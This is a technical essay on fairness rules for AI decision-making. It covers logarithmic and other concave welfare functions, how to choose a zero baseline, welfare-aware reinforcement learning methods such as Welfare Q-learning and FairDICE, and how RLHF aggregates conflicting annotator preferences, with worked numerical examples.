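The logarithmic rule doesn't depend on the units used to measure each user's reward. Fan and colleagues count this as a practical advantage, since engineers don't need to tune the scale of each user's reward. An engineer could check that the scale doesn't matter by rescaling one user's rewards and retraining the agent.

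The logarithmic rule ignores the factor k whether it comes from a choice of units or from a real difference between people. Suppose one treatment would extend a patient's life from one day to two, and another would extend a different patient's life from 10 years to 19. The rule prefers the first treatment, because doubling is more than multiplying by 1.9. That ranking would stay the same if the first patient's units changed from days to years, or if that patient's actual days were multiplied by a thousand in every outcome. A designer who chooses the logarithm to avoid comparing people's units therefore also gives up the ability to count one person's gain as larger than another's in absolute terms.

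### Zero

The logarithmic rule ranks (4, 5) above (2, 9), because 4 × 5 is 20 and 2 × 9 is 18. Adding 10 to every number reverses the ranking, because 14 × 15 is 210 and 12 × 19 is 228. The linear rule ranks the second outcome higher by 2 units in both cases.

Adding any constant greater than 1 flips this choice. In (2, 9), a little extra benefit counts 4.5 times as much for the worse-off person, but in (12, 19) it counts only about 1.6 times as much. As the added constant grows, the ratio approaches 1 and the rule approaches the linear one. Moving the zero can therefore weaken or strengthen priority, as changing alpha can, so a designer who accepts a default zero leaves much of the decision to that default, however carefully they choose alpha.

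The logarithm and steeper rules go to minus infinity at zero, and below zero the logarithm and the square root have no real value. Some members of the family are defined for negative numbers, but *Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel 2021) shows that they give perverse results there. At alpha = 3, the total rises when people below zero become even worse off. At alpha = 2/3, it rises when benefits are transferred from a worse-off person to a better-off one, if both are below zero. Nebel argues that if zero means a life not worth living, we can never be sure that everyone will stay above it.

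No other concave sum solves the problem if changing everyone's units by the same factor must not affect the ranking. Nebel's proof starts with everyone at zero and supposes that one person's gain of 1 exactly makes up for another's loss of w. Doubling the numbers can't change this, so a gain of 2 exactly makes up for a loss of 2w. Dividing the gain of 2 equally between two people, and the loss of 2w equally between two others, is an improvement by the Pigou-Dalton principle. But the result is two copies of the original exchange, each of which was neutral, so it can't be an improvement.

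A common workaround is to add 1 to each benefit before taking the logarithm, which keeps the score finite at zero but makes the choice depend on the unit of measurement. Under that rule, (0, 5) beats (1, 1), since 1 × 6 is more than 2 × 2. Measured in tenths of a unit, the same outcomes are (0, 50) and (10, 10), and the second wins by 121 to 51. Nebel argues that rules should apply to quantities, such as 1 util, rather than bare numbers. Someone who switches to tenths must then add 10 instead of 1, which keeps the ranking the same. The workaround is coherent if the designer can say how much benefit the added 1 stands for and why that amount matters.

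Another option is to measure gains from a baseline, such as the current service or what each person would get without an agreement, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. A baseline gives every stakeholder a zero point, but the rule then favours the people who have gained least from the system, who may already be the best off. The logarithm also rules out any update that would leave someone exactly at the baseline.

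Setting zero at the worst available option creates a different problem, because adding an option that nobody would choose can reverse the decision. In Nebel's example, Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can either raise both by 1 or raise Bob alone by 3. With zero at the lowest level in either option, the outcomes are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and the sum of square roots is higher for helping both, at 2 against 1.73. Now add a third option that would make each of them 100 units worse off. Zero moves down by 100, the first two outcomes become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the sum is higher for helping Bob alone, at 20.15 against 20.10.

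When the right zero baseline is uncertain, a designer can test a range of baselines. Sen proposed something similar for uncertain comparisons between people, ranking one outcome above another only if it comes out ahead on every plausible scale. He thought we could accept, for instance, that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. If (4, 5) beats (2, 9) for every baseline the designer considers reasonable, the exact choice of baseline doesn't affect the ranking. If the ranking flips within the reasonable range, this test can't determine which outcome is better.

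### Who counts as one?

Suppose a system has 1,000 units to divide among 1,000 equally productive users, 900 in one group and 100 in another. Maximizing the sum of the square roots of individual users' benefits gives everyone 1 unit. Applying the square root to each group's total instead gives each group 500 units, because each group now counts as one stakeholder. Each member of the small group then gets 5 units instead of 1, nine times as much as each member of the large group.

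| What the square root is applied to | Units per person, group of 900 | Units per person, group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's benefit | 1 | 1 |
| Each group's total | 0.56 | 5 |
| Each group's average | 0.11 | 9 |
| Each group's average, multiplied by its size | 1 | 1 |

Using averages instead of totals makes the gap much wider here, even though averages might seem fairer because they adjust for size. One unit raises the small group's average nine times as much as it would raise the large group's, so the small group appears nine times as productive. Multiplying each transformed average by the number of members removes the effect.

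In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) study how to train one AI system on feedback from several "parties", each a person or a group. They give the parties equal weight and acknowledge that this is a normative choice. Equal weighting also gives groups a reason to split. If the group of 100 registers as two groups of 50, a rule that adds the square roots of group totals gives its members 6.7 units each instead of 5. Donors can gain a similar advantage in quadratic funding by using fake accounts.

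Scoring groups also ignores how benefits are divided within each group. If one member takes all 500 of the small group's units, the group's total and average stay the same. The prioritarian argument is about how well off each person is, so someone who accepts it has little reason to apply the curve to groups unless the only data available is on groups, or the benefit goes to a group as a whole, as better support for a minority language does.

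### The missing baseline in learned rewards

Developers often train language models using people's choices between pairs of responses. The Bradley-Terry model converts those choices into numerical rewards. It assumes that someone prefers response A to response B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 means about 73%. Only the difference appears in the formula, so adding 10 to every reward predicts exactly the same choices. If (2, 9) and (4, 5) were two users' fitted rewards for two responses, the data would support (12, 19) and (14, 15) equally well, and the logarithmic rule would choose a different response.

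The unknown constant in a reward does no harm when a system only needs to pick the best response for one person. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the reward then only has to put responses in the right order. But Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) warn in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the constant can differ from one prompt to the next, and that it affects the result of any nonlinear transformation.

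The unit of reward is also doubtful. In this model, a large difference in reward means that a person chooses consistently, so someone with a mild but steady preference can have larger differences than someone who cares a great deal but answers carelessly. Treating these differences as comparable gains assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy, and even the linear rule depends on that assumption.

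Researchers set the zero point in several ways. Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every party's reward, large enough to keep all values positive, and state that different constants may lead to different policies. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, assume an outside option that is worth zero to every user. Their method aims to rank responses by average utility. Moving the zero doesn't change that ranking, but it could change the ranking under a concave rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, review results that assume every reward lies between 0 and 1. A designer can meet this assumption by rescaling each person's rewards so that their worst response gets 0 and their best gets 1. Wang and colleagues subtract the reward of a reference response from the reward of each response to the same prompt.

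| Normalization | What a concave rule then assumes |
|---|---|
| Add one constant for everyone | The constant is the true distance from zero, and is the same for all |
| Set an outside option at zero | Some option leaves everyone equally well off |
| Set each person's worst at 0 and best at 1 | Everyone has the same amount at stake |
| Subtract the reward of a reference response | The reference is equally good for everyone |

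Setting each person's worst response at 0 has the same weakness as Nebel's example, because adding a terrible response to the list can change the choice among the others. It also makes the logarithmic rule reject any response that is somebody's worst, even if that person barely minds it.

Wang and colleagues' method avoids negative inputs by using a different curve. After subtracting the reference reward, they convert the result to a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and take its logarithm. They designed this to combine properties such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but the same calculation can be applied to two users. Suppose each user has a 90% probability of preferring response A to the reference, while the probabilities for response B are 45% and 99%. The raw rewards have the same total for both responses, but the logarithms have a higher total for A, because 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81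 and 0.45 × 0.99 is about 0.45. If the two users' judgements are independent, each product is the probability that both users would prefer that response to the reference.

The curve flattens above the reference but is almost straight far below it. A user with a 5% chance of preferring the response to the reference gets nearly the same weight as one with a 0.5% chance, so the rule gives little extra priority to the very worst off. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used a reward higher than those of about 85% of the original model's responses.

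A concave rule needs data about individuals, whichever baseline is used. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to every annotator with one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. The linear rule ranks the two equally, while the logarithmic rule ranks the first higher. If each annotator compares the responses only once, each response wins half the time, as it would if every annotator were indifferent. Two comparisons from each annotator can be enough to distinguish these cases, under some conditions on how preferences vary.

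### Does it pay to understate?

People whose benefits are already high have a reason to understate them to a system that uses a concave rule. In the earlier example where Ben starts at 10, Ana starts at 40 and an hour of tutoring adds 1 unit for either of them, a strictly concave rule gives Ben all 20 hours. If Ana claims to start at 0, she gets 15 of them. The lie wouldn't help under the linear rule, because starting levels don't affect how it divides the hours.

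If Ana understates how much she gains from each hour, the effect is different. Suppose both students start from zero, and Ana gains 4 units an hour while Ben gains 1, but Ana claims to gain only 2.

| Rule | Ana's hours if honest | Ana's hours if she claims to gain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 100 |
| Square root | 80 | 67 |
| Logarithm | 50 | 50 |
| Alpha = 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Max-min | 20 | 33 |

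Under the square root this lie loses her hours, and she would do better to exaggerate. Under the linear rule Ana already gets every hour, but Ben could take them all by claiming to gain more than 4. Only the logarithm gives neither student a reason to overstate or understate their gains. That protection disappears when people can misreport which goods they prefer, as in the flat and boat example, or what their baseline is. When Carlie and Dave bargained over 100 dollars, she could get 40 elsewhere and he could get nothing, so he received 30. If he claims to have an offer of 20, he receives 40, because the rule scores gains from a baseline. When a rule scores total well-being instead, people gain by appearing worse off.

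Annotators who only choose between responses can still influence the level of benefit the system infers for them, even though they can't state it directly. If the system measures rewards relative to a reference response, someone who keeps choosing the reference appears poorly served and gets more weight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that ordinary reward learning from pooled comparisons can also encourage strategic answers when people's preferences differ.

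Zhong and colleagues assume that people give honest feedback. They cite a 2025 analysis by Kleine Buening and co-authors, which found that honesty isn't always the best strategy under methods like theirs, and that encouraging it can conflict with maximizing welfare. Park, Liu and Kong (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose a method designed to give people a reason to report truthfully while still maximizing a social welfare function. To measure starting levels, a designer can use records such as past usage or waiting times instead of asking people. Records are harder to fake than answers, but a user who learns that light users get priority can use the service less.

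## What do reinforcement learning agents do when the rule is concave?

An agent that acts over many steps needs to record what each user has received, because under a concave rule the value of its next step depends on those amounts. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) describe an agent that has given two users (10, 0) units so far and whose last action can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). They use a generalized Gini rule, but a sum of square roots shows the same effect. If we score only the last action, (5, 5) ranks higher, by 4.47 to 3.16. If we include the earlier 10 units, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), and (10, 10) ranks higher, by 6.32 to 6.11.

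Under the linear rule, the earlier units add 10 to both options, so the agent can ignore them. Standard reinforcement learning depends on this. The agent estimates how much reward can still come from each state and picks the action with the best estimate, assuming that the best plan from a state doesn't depend on how the agent reached it. Fan and colleagues point out that this assumption fails under a concave rule. In their example, an assistant that buys a household's groceries can't choose a fair dessert this week without knowing who got their favourite last week.

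### What an agent loses without a memory

Fan and colleagues construct a task in which an agent with memory scores far higher than one without. First, one of n users, picked at random, gets 1 unit. The agent then has to leave one user out while everyone else gets 1 unit. If it remembers who was picked in the first round, it leaves that person out, everyone finishes with 1 unit, and the geometric mean of their benefits is 1. An agent without memory has to guess. It guesses right with probability 1/n, and any wrong guess leaves someone with nothing and a geometric mean of 0, so its average score is 1/n, or 0.01 with 100 users.

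The gap is so large because the geometric mean is zero whenever any user has nothing. It is smaller under the square-root rule, where, with ten users, a wrong guess scores 9.41 instead of 10 and the agent without a memory averages 9.47. The gap also depends on scoring each episode separately (the ex post approach). If the agent averages each user's benefit over many episodes before applying the rule, random guessing gives each user an expected 1 unit, so having a memory doesn't improve the score.

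Even when an agent has a memory, its best policy can be hard to compute. Fan and colleagues prove this by turning the problem of dividing indivisible items into a task where items arrive one at a time and the agent only decides who gets each one. A policy within 1% of the best geometric mean would also divide the items to within 1% of the best, but no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best division unless P = NP. Nothing in the task is random or hidden, so the difficulty doesn't come from having to learn about an unknown environment.

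### Welfare Q-learning, step by step

Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with one number for every action in every state, which estimates the total reward to come if the agent takes that action. In Fan and colleagues' version, Welfare Q-learning, each entry is a list with one number per user. The agent starts every episode with a running total of zero for each user, then repeats four steps:

1. For each available action, it adds the table entry to the running totals and applies the rule to the result. It takes the action with the highest score, or occasionally a random one in order to explore.
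2. It observes what each user receives and which state comes next.
3. In the new state, it finds the action whose table entry scores highest without the running totals. It then moves the entry for the action it has just taken part of the way towards the reward received plus that best entry.
4. It adds the reward to the running totals.

(Later rewards usually count for slightly less than earlier ones, so the agent also discounts the totals and the table entries to the same starting date.)

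The agent uses the running totals in step 1 but not in step 3, so it can choose a worse action. Suppose it uses the logarithmic rule, the totals are again (10, 0), and one action leads to a later choice between (0, 10) and (5, 5). Without the totals, (5, 5) scores higher, so the table records that this action will bring (5, 5). Another action would bring (2, 7) at once. The agent compares (15, 5) with (12, 7) and takes the second action, because 12 × 7 = 84 is more than 15 × 5 = 75. But if it had taken the first action, it would have chosen (0, 10) on arrival and finished with (10, 10), for a product of 100. Fan and colleagues describe the table entries as lower-bound estimates of what the agent can achieve and don't claim that the resulting policy is the best one.

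The published proof that the table always settles appears to have a gap. It relies on a lemma that an update brings any two tables closer together. Suppose one table lists (10, 1) and (1, 10.1) for two actions, and another lists (10.1, 1) and (1, 10). Corresponding numbers in the two tables differ by at most 0.1. The logarithmic rule picks the second action from the first table and the first action from the second table, so one update uses (1, 10.1) and the other uses (10.1, 1). The numbers now differ by 9.1 before discounting. Learning did converge in the experiments, though more slowly as the number of users grew.

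### Taxis and swords

Fan and colleagues tested the method on two small grid worlds, averaging 50 runs. In the first, a taxi carries one passenger at a time along several routes, and each route counts as a user. They compared Welfare Q-learning with three alternatives:

- a linear agent with the best fixed weights they could find
- an agent that switches at regular intervals between the policies that are best for each route alone
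- an agent that uses the Welfare Q-learning table but ignores the running totals

The linear agent completed the most trips and had the lowest geometric mean, because it concentrated on the closest pick-up and drop-off points. No set of weights made it serve every route. Welfare Q-learning had the highest geometric mean and the second-highest total. The same tabular method without the running totals did worse on both measures, because an agent without a memory can treat the routes evenly only by driving one long loop. An agent that tracks the totals can work on one route for a while and then move to another. The switching agent came close to Welfare Q-learning, but only after a search for the best switching interval, which was 227 steps.

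In the second world, the agent gathers gold, gems and swords that appear and disappear at random. Switching worked less well here, because an agent that is collecting gold walks past nearby gems. The linear agent tended to neglect swords. With the reward for a sword raised to 50, it went after swords and ignored gems instead. The logarithmic agent collected much the same mixture under both reward settings.

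This result is expected because changing the units of one person's benefit doesn't change how a sum of logarithms ranks the options. It would hold even if a sword really were worth 50 times as much to someone.

### Choosing how often to visit each state

The problem becomes much easier when the rule applies to each user's expected return, which is the ex ante approach. Instead of valuing one step at a time, a designer can ask how often the agent should take each action in each state. Let d(s, a) be the frequency with which it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. If rᵢ(s, a) is what user i receives each time, then

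expected return of user i = Σ d(s, a) × rᵢ(s, a)

The frequencies have to be consistent with how the environment works, since an agent can't leave a room more often than it enters or starts there. These constraints are linear, and each user's return is linear in the frequencies. A concave rule applied to those returns therefore has no local peak lower than the highest one, so a program that keeps improving the frequencies will reach the best ones. The resulting policy takes each action in a given state with probability equal to that action's frequency divided by the total for all actions there. It needs no memory, but it may have to choose at random.

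Kim and colleagues note that with a single state and the logarithmic rule, the problem takes a form similar to the Eisenberg-Gale program for dividing goods. Randomness replaces splitting the goods, because a 30% chance of an item counts like 30% of the item. The ex ante problem therefore avoids the hardness result for indivisible items.

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, give an argument for choosing the logarithm. They adapt the axioms for Nash welfare to policies and prove that only the product of expected returns, or an increasing function of it, satisfies all of them. One axiom requires the ranking of two policies to depend only on the ratio of each stakeholder's returns under them. Anyone who thinks the absolute size of a gain matters will reject that axiom, and so will reject this argument against the square root. Mandal and Gan also show, without relying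 on the axioms, that the logarithmic policy gives each of n stakeholders at least 1/n of what they would get under the max-min policy. In the worst case, someone gets barely more than that.

### Weights that set themselves

At the best policy, the agent acts as if it weighted each user's return by the slope of the rule at that return, which is 1/return for the logarithm and 1/(2√return) for the square root. The optimization determines these weights, so nobody has to choose them in advance.

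As in the tutoring problem, an ordinary linear agent with those weights fixed may not find the same policy. In an example from Kim and colleagues, an agent chooses once between an action that gives users A and B rewards of (1, 4) and one that gives them (3, 1). Kim and colleagues solve the example for the logarithm, and the table adds the other rules.

| Rule | Chance of the first action | Expected returns (A, B) | Total |
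|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 1.00, 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Square root | 77% | 1.47, 3.30 | 4.77 |
| Logarithm | 58% | 1.83, 2.75 | 4.58 |
| Alpha = 2 | 49% | 2.02, 2.47 | 4.49 |
| Max-min | 40% | 2.20, 2.20 | 4.40 |

The logarithmic weights are 1/1.83 for A and 1/2.75 for B, or about 0.55 and 0.36. A linear agent with those weights scores both actions at 2, so every policy is equally good and it has no reason to choose the first action 58% of the time. The square-root rule and the rule with alpha = 2 give different weights but the same 3 to 2 ratio, because an agent mixes two actions only when they score the same, and here that requires a 3 to 2 ratio. Fixed weights in that ratio are therefore consistent with three different policies and can't reliably produce any of them.

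### Learning from records

Kim and colleagues built the FairDICE method on this idea. FairDICE learns from a fixed set of past records instead of by trial and error. It finds the policy and the weights together, and it penalizes policies that depart too far from the behaviour in the records, because its estimates for such policies would be unreliable.

The penalty also removes the tie. If the first action makes up 70% of the records in the example above, the logarithmic agent takes it 66% of the time with the penalty strength Kim and colleagues chose. A linear agent with the same weights and penalty does the same. A designer could then find the policy by trying many sets of weights, but that search grows quickly with the number of users, while FairDICE adds one extra number per user.

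The first test takes place in a building with four rooms and three goals, and each goal counts as a stakeholder. The agent learned from 300 journeys made by a policy that moved at random. The geometric means in the table were calculated from the published sums of logarithms.

| Policy | Total return | Jain's index | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.024 | 0.710 | 0.005 |
| Linear rule | 0.086 | 0.500 | 0.003 |
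| Logarithmic rule | 0.082 | 0.996 | 0.028 |

The linear agent favoured the nearest goal, and its returns were less equal than those from random movement. The logarithmic agent divided its visits almost evenly and lost only about 5% of the total. This small loss suggests that the three goals were almost equally easy to reach, since dividing visits evenly would then reduce the total only slightly.

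Kim and colleagues tested alphas of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.25 in randomly generated environments with 50 states and three goals, using 1,000 random seeds. Raising alpha made returns more equal according to Jain's index, and the linear rule achieved the highest total, as the theory predicts. Surprisingly, the concave rules kept the total high across a wide range of penalty strengths. Kim and colleagues explain that a concave rule gives the agent less reason to keep pushing one return higher, so it strays less from what the records support. Concavity may therefore make an agent more cautious about its data as well as fairer. It's unclear whether much steeper rules would behave the same way, because the test stopped at an alpha of 1.25.

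They also used records from simulated robots with competing goals such as speed and low energy use. On five tasks with two goals each, FairDICE matched or beat the best geometric mean that existing methods reached with any of 30 sets of weights. The benchmark rescales each reward so that the lowest value in the records is 0 and the highest is 1. The logarithm's results depend on where zero is set, so different records could have led to a different balance between the goals.

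### Fair on average or fair every time?

An agent that is fair in expectation can be unfair in every episode. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three actions lead to returns for two users of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). A linear agent picks the first or the third, depending on its weights. The ex ante logarithmic agent picks one of those two at random, with equal probability, because each user's expected return is then 5 and the product is 25. The ex post agent picks (4, 4), because its product is 16 and the product for each of the other actions is 9.

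If the first user had already received 2 units, the totals would be (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27, and the ex post agent would switch to the third action. AETDICE handles this dependence on past benefits by including the running totals in the description of each state. It then rewards each step by how much it raises the score. Under the square root, taking a user from 4 units to 9 gives the agent a reward of 1, while taking another user from 0 to 5 gives it 2.24. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the score of the final totals, so standard methods work again. But the agent needs records that cover many combinations of past benefits as well as many states.

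In 100 episodes of a simulated taxi serving two groups of passengers, the ex post agent served both groups every time, while the ex ante agent served only one group per episode, which varied at random. In one situation where the taxi had already served the first group three times, the ex post agent went to the second group and the ex ante agent continued with the first. Which policy is better for the passengers depends on whether the same people come back.

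AETDICE can also apply one curve within each episode and another to the averages, with a gradually adjustable balance between the two approaches. This resembles Parfit's hybrid of ex ante and ex post priority. In a navigation task with three goals, the ex ante agent had higher average returns that varied widely between episodes, the ex post agent had lower average returns that varied less, and the blend fell in between.

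The two curves can bend in opposite ways. In another test, a four-legged robot earned rewards for moving in two perpendicular directions, and the researchers applied an exponential, which gets steeper as returns rise, to each episode's returns. With a plain sum of the results, a policy that favoured one direction scored 1,222 and one that gave both directions equal weight scored 689. Applying a logarithm, which is concave, to the averages across episodes made the robot go one way in some episodes and the other way in the rest, but never made it share its effort within an episode.

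These programs often don't use an exact logarithm. For the outer rule, AETDICE replaces the part of the curve below 1 with a parabola that is finite at zero. One stakeholder's fall from 1 to 0 then lowers the total by 1.5 points, and another's rise from 1 to about 4.5 makes up for it. Under the true logarithm, no finite gain could offset a fall to zero. Fan and colleagues similarly add a small constant to each return before taking logarithms. Such changes make training stable, but an agent described as maximizing Nash welfare may still leave someone with nothing.

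### One agent for many sets of weights

The designer may not know in advance how much priority the worst off should get. Siddique and colleagues train one neural network for many sets of generalized Gini weights, so that someone can choose among the policies later. They compare a version without memory, one with running totals, and one that has running totals and also chooses actions at random with learned probabilities.

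They tested these on three simulated tasks, with five runs each. In the first, the agent manages sea otters and the abalone they eat, both endangered. The second is a grid with gold, gems and stones. In the third, an online shop decides which of seven products to advertise. Their methods had higher Gini scores than three existing methods on every task, and the versions with a memory did better than the one without.

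Another measure, hypervolume, is roughly the size of the range of outcomes that at least one learned policy can match or beat. On the grid, it rose from 17.5 for the best existing method to 24.4 for the paper's full method. In the shop, it went from 10.55 to 10.62, with a spread of about 2 around each figure, so there was no clear difference.

According to one of their theorems, the best policy under a Gini rule is always one that a linear agent would choose for some set of weights, but this can fail if the agent can't randomise. Suppose the only possible returns are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With Gini weights of 2 and 1, (4, 4) is best, by 12 to 10. But no linear weights lead to it, because one of the other two always scores higher. The theorem holds if the agent can toss a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), which gives both users an expected 5, and if only expected returns matter. A designer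 who wants every episode to be fair can't rely on it, because each toss still leaves one user with 0.

### Bandits, and the cost of learning

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly from the same options and learns from the results, with no states to move between. An example is a workplace that picks one style of background music each day. Ahmed and Ghasemi study the case in which users only report which of two options they prefer. For each user, they score an option at twice the probability that the user would prefer it to their favourite, so the favourite scores 1.

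The experiment simulated ten users with random preferences over ten options and averaged the results over 30 runs. The agent that maximized Nash welfare first explored, then settled on a policy. For the plain sum, each figure in the table is the better of two algorithms' results.

| Method | Average benefit | Worst-off user's benefit | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the plain sum | 113,473 | 47,101 | 0.200 |
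| Maximize Nash welfare | 110,179 | 70,546 | 0.118 |
| Play a random user's favourite | 100,076 | 73,568 | 0.088 |

Maximizing Nash welfare lowered the average benefit by about 3% and raised the worst-off user's benefit by half. Picking a user at random each time and choosing their favourite option helped the worst-off user slightly more, but reduced the average by a further 9%. In another test, five or seven of the ten users shared a favourite. The agent that maximized the sum increasingly served that group, while the agents that maximized Nash welfare kept the other users' benefits high.

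An agent also loses score while it learns what is fair. Researchers call the total loss, compared with using the best policy from the start, regret. Ahmed and Ghasemi prove that in their setting regret must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. With a single user, it can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. The agent can only learn how an option compares with someone's favourite by choosing that favourite, even if everyone else dislikes it.

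Wang and Xu (2026), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*, study several agents that learn together but can communicate only with their neighbours in a changing network. Their method for Nash welfare has a regret bound of order T^(3/4), compared with T^(1/2) for their method for efficiency alone. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, these bounds are about 32,000 and 1,000. Wang and Xu conclude that fairness slows learning, but the evidence is weak because both bounds are upper limits for particular algorithms, and a better algorithm might close the gap. Ahmed and Ghasemi cite earlier work by Hossain and co-authors that reached T^(1/2) with Nash welfare when one central agent could see every user's reward. Much of the extra regret in the newer results may therefore come from limited information.

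Mandal and Gan prove that regret under Nash welfare grows exponentially with the number of stakeholders, while their upper limit on regret for max-min and the generalized Gini rule doesn't depend on that number. Much of this difference comes from the scale of the Nash welfare score, which is the product of everyone's returns. If each of n people can get up to H units, the score can reach Hⁿ. As a share of the largest possible score, their upper limit for Nash welfare is only about n times the one for max-min.

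### From grid worlds to services

These experiments mostly test whether an agent does what its rule implies. An agent trained to maximize the geometric mean should have the highest geometric mean, so the more useful figures are those it wasn't trained on, such as the total and the worst-off user's benefit. In the studies that report numbers for these, the total fell by only 3% to 5%. Neither result is a good forecast for a real service, because one comes from three goals in a small building and the other from ten users with randomly generated tastes. The possible loss grows with the number of stakeholders and with the differences in how hard they are to serve.

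In many of the tasks, the "users" are swords, species, products or a robot's speed. Balancing them is a reasonable test of the software, but nobody is better or worse off as a result, so these tasks can't show whether people would find the result fair or whether the benefit measure reflects their lives. The simulated users also never leave, change their minds or adjust their behaviour to get more from the system. A real taxi company that neglected a district might soon have no customers there, and its records would then make demand there look low.

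Siddique and colleagues cite studies that apply fairness rules of this kind to communication networks, traffic control and the ranking of search results or recommendations. Mandal and Gan report that health programmes have used bandit algorithms to improve access to care for mothers and children, and that researchers there found it fairer to maximize the minimum reward. To compare a concave rule with a linear one, such a service would have to run both on similar groups of people and record what each person received over months, including people who stopped using the service.

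## What happens when language models are trained on conflicting preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training method, first uses the Bradley-Terry formula to infer rewards from people's choices. The language model then learns to produce responses with high predicted rewards, while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour.

When annotators disagree, training a language model on their preferences combines those preferences somehow, even if nobody has chosen a rule for it. Developers affect the result when they decide whose comparisons to collect, whether to pool them, whether to fit one reward or several, and what the language model should maximize.

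### How pooled labels can favour a mild majority

Suppose 70% of users mildly prefer response A to response B, and 30% strongly prefer B. Giving A instead of B adds 1 unit of benefit for each person in the larger group and removes 3 units for each person in the smaller group. The average falls by 0.2 units, so the linear rule chooses B. If everyone starts equally well off, every concave rule also chooses B, because an uneven change that lowers the average also lowers a concave score.

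Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people in the larger group choose A 73% of the time and people in the smaller group choose it 5% of the time. If both groups label in proportion to their size, A wins 52.6% of the pooled comparisons, and a single reward model gives it the higher reward. Aouad and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that the strength of the smaller group's objection hardly matters. If A made each member of that group 1,000 units worse off instead of 3, they would almost never choose it, but A would still win 51% of the comparisons.

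So pooling preference data may not even produce the linear rule. When the data has a convenient statistical form, Aouad and colleagues show that pooling weights each person by the average of p(1 − p), where p is that person's chance of choosing one response over the other. Someone who is undecided gets a weight of 0.25, and someone who picks their favourite 95% of the time gets about 0.05. Pooling therefore gives more weight to people who don't much mind which response they get, rather than to people who are badly off, as a prioritarian would.

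Their alternative, the sign estimator, fits rewards to match the annotator's ranking of the two responses in as many comparisons as possible. They prove that it recovers the ranking by average benefit if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for each person who likes a response more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. Disagreement in the example above is lopsided, and the sign estimator would choose A there too.

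The sign estimator was tested against standard reward fitting in a simulation with 200 artificial personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The sign estimator did better even though the personas' disagreements weren't symmetric: it disagreed with the population's average preferences on about 8% of response pairs, compared with about 12% for standard fitting. A language model supplied the personas' preferences, so the test doesn't show how large the error would be with human annotators.

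### From a small difference to a fixed behaviour

The final stage of training can make a model almost always give one response even when its reward is only slightly higher than the alternative's. In the example, the pooled reward for A is 0.10 higher than for B. If the original model gave each response half the time, the trained model gives A 53% of the time at a penalty strength of 1, 89% at 0.05, and almost 100% at 0.01.

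*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which there is no penalty and two groups are almost the same size. The slightly larger group gets its preferred response every time. If a few people change their minds, the model switches entirely to the response the other group prefers.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a model which keeps the probabilities in the labels has the same average effect on each person as picking an annotator at random for every question and following their choice. The proof assumes that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of measurable features of the response. A minority gets its way some of the time under such a model, but its members can't give up a question they hardly care about to get their way on one that matters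 to them.

### Separate rewards and explicit rules

Developers can apply a rule deliberately by sorting annotators into groups, fitting a reward for each group, and training the language model on a combination of those rewards. In 2024, Zhong and colleagues analysed this approach for several rules, including linear and Nash. MaxMin-RLHF, a method introduced by Chakraborty and colleagues the same year, trains on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

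Suppose a model gets health questions and legal questions equally often. A large group, 80% of users, wants blunt answers to both, and a small group wants cautious ones. The large group cares more about health, and the small group cares more about law. Compared with a style chosen by coin toss, a group's preferred style is worth 3 units more on the topic it cares about more and 1 unit more on the other. The opposite style is worth 3 units less and 1 unit less, respectively.

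The table shows each person's total benefit from one question of each kind. Every user counts equally under the linear and logarithmic rules. Learned rewards have no natural zero, so zero in the logarithmic row is the value of a coin toss. The results for pooled labels assume that annotators always choose their preferred style and that the model keeps the probabilities in the labels.

| Method | Large group | Small group | Average |
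|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled labels | 2.40 | −2.40 | 1.44 |
| Linear | 4.00 | −4.00 | 2.40 |
| Linear, but nobody below zero | 2.67 | 0 | 2.13 |
| Logarithm | 2.13 | 1.60 | 2.03 |
| Max-min | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under the linear rule, the small group gets nothing it wants, while a model trained with max-min gives blunt answers about health and cautious ones about law. Training on pooled labels does worse than max-min both on average and for the small group, because the labels record who prefers what but not which topic each group cares about.

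The third row uses a harm floor, one of the methods that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose. The model maximizes the average while keeping everyone at or above a chosen level. The researchers prove that this is the same as maximizing a weighted sum that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. Here, each member of the small group needs a third more weight than before. Raising the floor as high as possible produces the max-min rule.

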